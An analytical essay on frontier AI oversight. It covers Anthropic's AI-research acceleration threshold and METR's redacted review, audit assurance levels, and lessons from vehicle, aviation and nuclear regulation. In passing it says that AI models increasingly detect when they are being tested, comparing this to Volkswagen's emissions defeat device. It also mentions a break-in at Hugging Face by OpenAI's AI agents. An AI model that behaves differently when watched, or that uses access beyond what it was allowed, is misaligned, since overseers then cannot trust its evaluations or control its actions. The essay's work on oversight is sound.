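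METR was right about this. Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Readers of the public version would have learned that the company was below its threshold, while the private version showed that it might be above. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

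Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Expectation is the better trigger for an early-warning threshold. A slope takes months of new models to measure, and waiting until the whole interval was above 2 could mean acting a year late. Relying on expectation also lets Anthropic act without first settling whether the current ratio is 1.6 or 1.9. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a slope, and a company that preferred to wait could have defended a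 forecast of 1.8 just as easily.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, its plan calls for:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for problems
- systematic tests of its models' behavior
- risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

The stricter industry-wide recommendations, which don't bind Anthropic, include controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't evade.

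The threshold is also supposed to match what the policy calls "highly capable" models, which are the models covered by Anthropic's conditional promises to delay development. One of those promises applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model and has a clear lead, so a declaration based on future models could trigger it. But Anthropic would still have to conclude that no competitor was close.

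### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI, and Anthropic's threshold falls between them. A model reaches "High" if, relative to 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months.

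Cotra's production model allows a rough comparison. The table assumes that training compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to AI progress, as in Anthropic's example, and that an assistant doubles a researcher's output. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Threshold | Overall pace of progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 1.2 times | 2 times |
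| Anthropic | 2 times | 9 times |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 times | 81 times |

For the bottom row, making five normal years of progress in one would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast, and nine squared is 81. Different exponents would change the exact figures but not the order of the rows. A company could therefore be well past OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level.

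OpenAI's Critical level measures something easy to understand, since anyone inside the company can count the weeks between two models. It is harder to decide whether a new model is as big an improvement as o3 was over o1. To decide that, OpenAI would need either a capability index, with the problems Anthropic's has, or a committee's judgement. The High level measures how much AI helps researchers instead of how much AI progresses, so it depends on the kind of evidence that METR found unreliable in surveys and trials.

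### A steady slope at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, as it did at Anthropic, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. The share of code that AI writes is a poor proxy for the pace of research, since two companies with similar shares reported quite different slopes.

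The contrast between Anthropic and DeepMind may be real. METR found a lower ratio when it included everyone's models, as we would expect if Anthropic has accelerated and its competitors mostly haven't. But DeepMind used its own index and Anthropic used AECI, and nobody has published scores for both companies' internal models on one scale. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's data also gave ratios as low as 1.1, which would look much like a steady rate.

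DeepMind's own account has also changed. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. That could be true even with the index still rising at its old rate, if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in July to exclude that situation, so AI could then account for half of a lab's progress without the lab reaching the threshold.

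## Who checks that a threshold has or has not been crossed

Anthropic wrote its threshold for AI-driven progress, held most of the evidence, and announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. In ISO/IEC terms, this was a self-declaration. METR studied the evidence before the announcement, but Anthropic didn't need its agreement.

An independent body can certify whether a threshold has been crossed only if the test is public and two competent testers would get the same answer from it. The assessor also needs access to the system and no stake in the outcome, and the result must have a consequence. The UN's cut-in rule for lane-keeping cars meets all of these conditions. Anyone can read the formula, a second laboratory can repeat the track test, a national authority has access to the car and its documents, and a car that fails doesn't get approval.

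US federal vehicle safety standards must be "stated in objective terms", and in 1972 an appeals court applied this requirement when Chrysler and other carmakers challenged a rule on airbags and similar devices. The government had described the rule's crash-test dummy so loosely that two conforming dummies could give different readings. The court held that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that the result must come from instruments rather than people's opinions. Few AI thresholds would meet this standard. For example, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell on both sides of the cut-off, depending on how the analyst handled the data.

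### Approval before sale, or recall after it

Suppose a company wants to sell a new car in both Germany and Texas.

To sell a car in Germany, the maker needs a type approval, which it can seek from the approval authority of any EU country. A laboratory designated by the authority runs or witnesses the tests. The authority reviews the results and checks that the factory can build every car to match the one tested. Its approval is valid throughout the EU, and the maker then issues a certificate with each car stating that it matches the approved type.

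In Texas, no federal agency has to approve the car's crash safety. The maker decides from its own evidence that the car meets every applicable federal standard, and attaches a label saying so. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, buys some cars and tests them. If one fails, the maker generally has to notify owners and fix the problem free of charge. NHTSA can also seek a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard.

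Regulatory action can come late. Tesla introduced Autopilot's steering feature in 2015. In December 2023, after an investigation of more than two years, it recalled about two million cars in the United States because the feature's checks on driver attention could be inadequate. No federal standard specified a test for those checks, so Tesla had no standard to certify them against.

Approval before sale can fail too, because a maker can design for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The cars passed in Europe and in the United States, where emissions, unlike crash safety, need a government certificate before sale. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides when measured with portable instruments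 on ordinary roads. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The EU kept type approval but added checks after sale. Since 2020 each country has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there, and the European Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Recent AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so an evaluator who examines a model only once, in an obvious test setting, could make the same mistake as the emissions laboratories.

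A company can switch off an AI model in minutes if it runs only on the company's servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A model may also be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it, so a check before sale could come too late. These are good reasons to require approval before use, at least for the most dangerous abilities, but an approval authority would need objective tests, which do not yet exist for AI.

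### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing pays its authorized employees, but they act for the government when they sign a certification document.

The 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated its angle to the airflow was too high. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic" on the FAA's scale, because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't prevent a design that relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing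 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so the pilots in the tests had an easier job than the pilots on the two flights. Boeing had chosen the wrong verbal category, which determined the permitted failure rate and the design rules.

An international panel of aviation regulators found that MCAS wasn't evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it properly. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. Congressional investigators also cited a 2016 company survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

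Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Keeping delegation was reasonable, since the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. But a regulator should be much more reluctant to delegate the hazard rating than the calculations that depend on it. The hazard rating is the step that went wrong at Boeing, and an AI company keeps control of the equivalent step if it decides alone which dangers matter, even if it lets outsiders rerun its benchmarks.

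### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI evaluation gives the outside checker less authority than any of these systems.

| System | Who sets the requirement | Who checks before use | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| European type approval | Regulators | A national authority and its designated laboratory | No sale, or a later recall and fines |
| US vehicle self-certification | Regulators | The maker | Recall and fines after sale |
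| US aircraft certification | Regulators | The FAA and company employees acting for it | No certificate, or a later grounding |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Measures that Anthropic chose |

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore checked records and explanations, which in ISO/IEC terms is closer to an audit than to a test.

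METR took no payment, though it received free tokens for running Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR was arguably more financially independent than a European vehicle laboratory, which the carmaker pays.

METR's right to information was much weaker. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR got more access than it expected. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, whereas a carmaker seeking type approval can't cancel the brake test.

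### What readers couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers speed up.

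METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

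That reason is plausible, since competitors would value an estimate of how much each research method had helped. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion, and readers of the public version cannot tell whether one would. Giving the full report to another evaluator or a regulator would allow a second opinion without informing competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should get the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

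Earlier reviews had fewer gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Redactions probably matter more when a review assesses how fast a company is progressing, because the evidence for a safety conclusion is then also a guide to building better models.

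On October 15, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them now had company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides which findings fall into them.

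Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority to demand records, and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic set December 15 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

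Access doesn't make results comparable either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent. She also said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). By the standard in the Chrysler case, an assessment that only one team can carry out isn't yet an objective test.

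### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and didn't give more specific reasons.

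Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said the three feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

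Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason, since working with an evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. But whichever account is right, engineers who don't know what they may share will probably tell the next evaluator less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, what staff may disclose and who settles doubtful cases.

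### Audits with deadlines

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Each will also form an internal team to monitor safety. The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalty for missing the deadline.

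中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that the companies will publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and establish minimum internal controls by the end of January. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum controls. That is tolerable if the auditors spend the month learning how each company works, but it would be a problem if a company used the appointment itself as evidence of safety.

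Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state to do so. Annual audits are limited because a company may release several models between audits.

The European Union has stronger powers but relies less on routine outside checks. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient or it suspects systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took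 effect in August 2026.

Europe approves cars before sale, but its system for general-purpose AI is closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The developer assesses its own model, and the regulator, the AI Office, can intervene afterwards. The AI Office needs expert staff to use its powers well, and it gets some outside technical help, including from METR.

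### Four levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe a week of reading company documents or a year of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the whole organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

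METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as deep access to internal data. But METR relied on records the company supplied, and the company could refuse requests. Boeing's deception of the FAA shows why the top level matters, since a review that assumes honest answers can fail when the company has the most to hide.

The assurance levels are also tiers defined in words, so two auditors could disagree about whether their access was deep enough for AAL-2. Somebody would need to write checkable criteria, perhaps a list of records the auditor must see and staff the auditor must be able to interview in private. Even without such criteria, the levels improve on the single word "audited" because they prompt readers to ask what the auditor took on trust.

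Brundage and colleagues also address auditors' incentives. They propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems or could sell such audits, so they may benefit from the proposals, but most of these safeguards would constrain auditors too.

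An audit also goes out of date. The paper recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For example, a finding that a model's biology filters work might apply only to one version of the model and one version of the filter. If the company replaced either, the finding would no longer count until someone repeated the check.

### Auditing against an undefined standard

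*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' claims is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because a field can't develop safety standards from judgments that nobody else can examine.

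The objection is right about certification. ISO/IEC's definition requires an assessor to show that an object fulfills specified requirements, and "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is not a specified requirement. An auditor who signed that sentence would be giving an expert opinion, possibly a well-founded one, but a certificate would make the opinion look like a measurement.

Many of a company's other claims are specific enough to check. An auditor can use logs to confirm that a company ran its tests on schedule, or recalculate an uplift ratio from the participants' scores. This is how METR (2026) caught the miscounted answer in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. METR only had to compare Anthropic's claims with the evidence for them, so it didn't need an industry standard for AI risk.

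This kind of audit is worth having now, but it rewards vagueness. If one company promises to test every model within 30 days and another promises to test "regularly", an auditor can catch the first company testing on day 33 but will struggle to fault the second. The company that made the more useful promise gets the worse report. Auditors can partly correct for this by listing the claims that were too vague to check alongside the false ones.

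## Who should set the numbers

METR could check whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but it had no say in Anthropic's choice of two as the factor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation a government agency, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul wanted something similar for AI, with input from companies, academics and civil society. According to Jackson and colleagues, there was still no published set of thresholds that everyone accepted by January 2026, and most existing thresholds for cyberattacks were in company frameworks.

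### Two questions in every cut-off

Anyone who sets a cut-off has decided, knowingly or not, how much harm to expect at each possible value and how much harm is acceptable. Evidence can answer the first question, at least in principle, but no experiment can answer the second.

Anthropic's limit on the uplift ratio for biological weapons is 2.8. In the earlier invented example of ten attempted attacks a year, a model with an uplift ratio of R adds 1,000 × (R − 1) expected deaths a year, so this limit allows 1,800. Someone who expects one attempt a year would calculate that the same limit allows 180. Someone who expects ten attempts but would accept only 100 added deaths a year would set the limit at 1.1.

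Two people can therefore agree on 2.8 for incompatible reasons, or argue about it at length without finding out whether they disagree about terrorists or about ethics.

Even the factual question involves some ethics. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, a tester who estimates R at 2.5, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.6, has to decide whether to compare the limit with the estimate or with the top of the interval. The choice depends on whether a needless safeguard is worse than a missed danger.

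Koessler and colleagues' method derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold. This mostly separates deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating which capabilities would exceed it, so different people can do each. Most companies never set a risk threshold, so they combine both judgments in a phrase like "significantly help", and a reader can't recover either one.

### How nuclear regulators chose

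The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and adopted them in 1986. It started with words. People living near a reactor should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". It then put numbers on "significant":

- For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal came to 5 in 10 million.
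- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. That came to about 2 in a million a year.

Anyone can look up the accident and cancer rates, but the 0.1% is a value judgement. The commissioners thought that at this level people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it, but no study could have shown that 0.1% was the right choice over 1% or 0.01%. Tying the goal to familiar risks makes it easier to explain, but read literally, the goal would let reactors become more dangerous if Americans had more car crashes.

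Only the NRC's commissioners, who are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could vote on the goals. Other people could attend workshops and comment on drafts. The agency tested a version of the goals for two years before adopting the final one. The goals guide the agency's rule-making, so a plant that misses one hasn't broken the law.

Britain's figures came from a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B. The inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish its view of what risks were tolerable so that the public could discuss it. HSE did so in 1988 and published a version for all industries in 2001. The upper limit on the annual risk of death was 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, who are paid for the job and have some choice about it. HSE regarded a risk below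 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

Between those limits, the owner must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 100 neighbors to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death a year, and a new valve would halve that risk. Over 40 years the valve would prevent 0.04 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000. If "grossly" means three times, the owner has to buy the valve unless it costs more than £240,000. The £2 million and the factor of three are value judgements too, but the method makes both visible to critics.

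HSE's officials wrote the limits after public consultation. The commission that oversaw the officials included people nominated by employers and trade unions. Parliament didn't enact the limits, and people living beside the plants had no vote on them.

The American goal for prompt deaths is 200 times stricter than Britain's upper limit for the public, and twice as strict as its "broadly acceptable" level. Much of the gap comes from comparing a goal with a limit, and the British figure also covers more than prompt deaths. Still, two careful regulators with similar reactors set figures that nobody could have derived from the engineering.

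### How examiners set a pass mark

Examining boards for professions such as medicine face a problem closer to the AI one. They need to determine the lowest test score that counts as "competent". Many use the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971.

A panel of practitioners first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every judge then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. Averaging a judge's estimates gives that judge's pass mark, and averaging across judges gives the panel's. Here is a very short exam:

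| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Judge's pass mark | 65% | 55% | 75% |

The panel's pass mark is 65%. With 12 judges who disagreed this much, the standard error of the average would be about 3 points. Moving the pass mark by that much in either direction can greatly change how many candidates fail. If their scores average 72% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a pass mark of 62% fails about 11% of them and one of 68% fails about 31%.

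The panel usually only recommends a number. For the US medical licensing exam, panels of physicians supply the judgements, and a management committee decides the pass mark after also considering surveys and failure rates. This split is sensible. Physicians can answer the factual question of whether a borderline candidate would know a drug's dose, but deciding how many weak doctors to tolerate in order to have enough doctors isn't purely a medical question.

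The factual estimates are less reliable than they look. In a 1998 study, James Impara and Barbara Plake asked sixth-grade science teachers to predict how their own students would do on a test. The teachers weren't very accurate about the class as a whole, and they were even less accurate about the borderline students, the ones who matter for Angoff's method.

Biosecurity experts could use the same procedure for AI tests, but they would have even less experience to draw on than teachers, who have met hundreds of borderline students. Nobody has watched a barely dangerous model help someone build a weapon. The method would still improve on current practice. Anthropic gave a cut-off of 27 out of 33 on its biological weapons questions without indicating how much the people who chose it had disagreed. Readers would treat the 27 differently if they knew that half of a panel had said 20 and the other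 half 33.

### Developers and standards committees

Developers know the most. They see results from unreleased models, understand how their own tests go wrong, and can change a bad threshold in weeks. Some have written usefully specific thresholds. Jackson and colleagues list one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, which applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

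Developers don't bear most of the harm. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million, and without them a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worth buying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 2,000 (50 million divided by 100 billion). But a developer that expects to pay for only 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, saves money by waiting until the chance exceeds 1 in 20. That threshold is a hundred times too lax, even if everyone involved is honest and calculates correctly.

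Ordinary risk management doesn't correct for this. "Risk bearing capacity", a standard technique that Ziosi and colleagues describe, measures how much risk an organization can take without jeopardizing its own stability or long-term goals. Shareholders can reasonably want to know this, but that much risk could be very bad for everyone else.

A standards committee limits any one company's influence by including experts from competitors, universities and testing firms. It also has decades of practice at writing requirements that two laboratories can apply in the same way. But its members are mostly people whose employers will pay for them to attend. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported on the European committee writing standards for the AI Act and found that 55% of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies.

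I suspect who sits on a standards committee matters less than people think, because these committees usually leave open how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to have criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. IEC 61508 defines its safety integrity levels precisely but leaves the owner to decide how many accidents to tolerate. The committees are right to hold back, since the engineers on them aren't elected, but this leaves the decision to the company.

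### Regulators

A regulator can apply one number to every company, demand the evidence behind a claim and punish false claims. It can also add up the risks across companies, which no developer can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, without clear criteria for the total. The same problem arises across companies. If 30 models each have a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 170 a year, even though every model is within a limit of 1 in 5,000.

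It is therefore odd that Ziosi and colleagues leave regulators off their list of who is best placed to work out acceptance criteria tied to harm. They name developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, and bring in regulators only for the later problem of getting companies to apply criteria consistently.

However, regulators are slow. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to set its safety goals. In late 2019, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page-long story. A regulator that started on AI safety goals then and took as long would finish in late 2026, with goals written for technology that had since been replaced.

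Regulators are also short of data. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on laws and institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without those reports, a regulator has to ask the companies what happened, and they may withhold information, as Boeing did from the FAA during certification of the 737 MAX.

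### Legislatures and the public

The obvious way to decide how much risk people should have to live with is to ask them or their representatives. Experts have no better claim than anyone else to say how many deaths a faster cure for cancer would justify. The people at risk from an AI-assisted pandemic include billions who don't own shares in an AI company or sit on any committee.

Legislatures have tried to set acceptable risks directly. In 1958 the US Congress banned any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, which amounts to a cut-off of zero. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban reached more substances whose risk was negligible. In 1992 a federal court held that regulators couldn't make an exception for tiny risks from pesticides. The zero cut-off was popular and easy to understand, and Congress took until 1996 to replace it for pesticide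 residues with a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

Asking the public has a different problem, which is that people give unstable answers about small probabilities. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated a cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Surveys of how much people would pay for safety show something similar. Someone who would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death ought to pay about $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, but James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that the amounts usually rose by much less.

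Experts' risk estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. The median was 10% for the chance that this happens because humans can't control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. The two questions went to different random groups, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a regulator using the survey could double the risk estimate by choosing the second wording.

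The best-developed surveys of acceptable risk from AI are about driving. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about 100 times lower than current traffic risk. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe on that measure, which would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. Even in a careful survey about a familiar danger, the tolerable and broadly acceptable levels of risk differ by a factor of at least twenty, so public opinion doesn't settle on a single number.

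The public also cares about more than the number of deaths. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared risks that people already faced and estimated that they accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. People have almost no choice about being exposed to a biological attack, so any acceptable level borrowed from car travel, which people mostly choose, is probably much too high.

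So it seems better to ask people for comparisons than for probabilities. Most people can say whether living near an AI laboratory should be as safe as living near a reactor, and why. Officials can then turn the answer into a number, as the NRC did with "no significant additional risk". There is some precedent for consulting the public on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behavior, though participants didn't have to consider probabilities as small as one in a million.

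### Mixed panels

Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals for multistakeholder panels of developers, independent scientists, officials and members of the public. These panels are appealing because each group can catch the others' mistakes. A virologist can tell a company that its test is too easy, a company engineer can tell the virologist that the model has already passed it, and someone who works in neither field can ask why 1,800 deaths would be acceptable.

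Whoever chooses the members can largely determine the result. Ziosi and colleagues also find that systematic methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. Community groups often can't send anyone to meetings where companies can always have a full-time lawyer.

The number a panel sets depends heavily on how it combines its members' answers. Suppose three members would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The mean is about 1 in 3,000, which comes almost entirely from the most permissive member's answer, while the median is 1 in 100,000. If the panel picks its method after seeing the votes, it is in effect choosing the result.

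I think a panel should recommend an acceptable level of risk, and people whom the public can remove, or whom elected politicians appoint, should vote on it. Independent specialists should then estimate which test scores correspond to that risk, using evidence the law requires developers to hand over. Developers would still choose how to meet the limit. Examiners and nuclear regulators already divide the work in roughly this way. This process would be slower than letting a company decide, and the specialists would often have to admit that they don't know.

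### Fixing the number now or later

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the usual economic account of when to fix numbers in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a court decides what a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" requires afterwards, when it applies the standard to a case. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to do the research first. Standards take more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to work it out. Kaplow therefore concluded that rules make more sense for conduct that comes up often.

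In simplified form, a rule is cheaper when

n × (s − r) > F

where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s and r are the costs of deciding one case under the standard and under the rule, and n is the number of cases before the rule goes out of date. Suppose it costs $20 million to research a good capability threshold, and a case costs $300,000 to judge without one and $50,000 with one. The rule pays for itself after 80 cases. If 40 models a year come close enough to need judging, a threshold that lasts three years is worth writing and one that lasts a year isn't.

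This is a real argument for waiting, since AI thresholds have quickly become outdated, including Anthropic's first ones for autonomy. A bad early number can also be hard to remove, as Congress found with food additives, and companies may build their products around it in the meantime.

But Kaplow's standards get their content from a court or some other independent decision-maker. When the only people who apply a phrase are the people it is supposed to restrain, the phrase means whatever they decide. Nobody could have made OpenAI choose its cautious reading of "many" hardened systems. That reading also didn't bind anyone else, whereas the next driver can learn from a court's ruling on reasonable speed. Waiting for a case to arise is also a poor plan, because the first case might be a pandemic.

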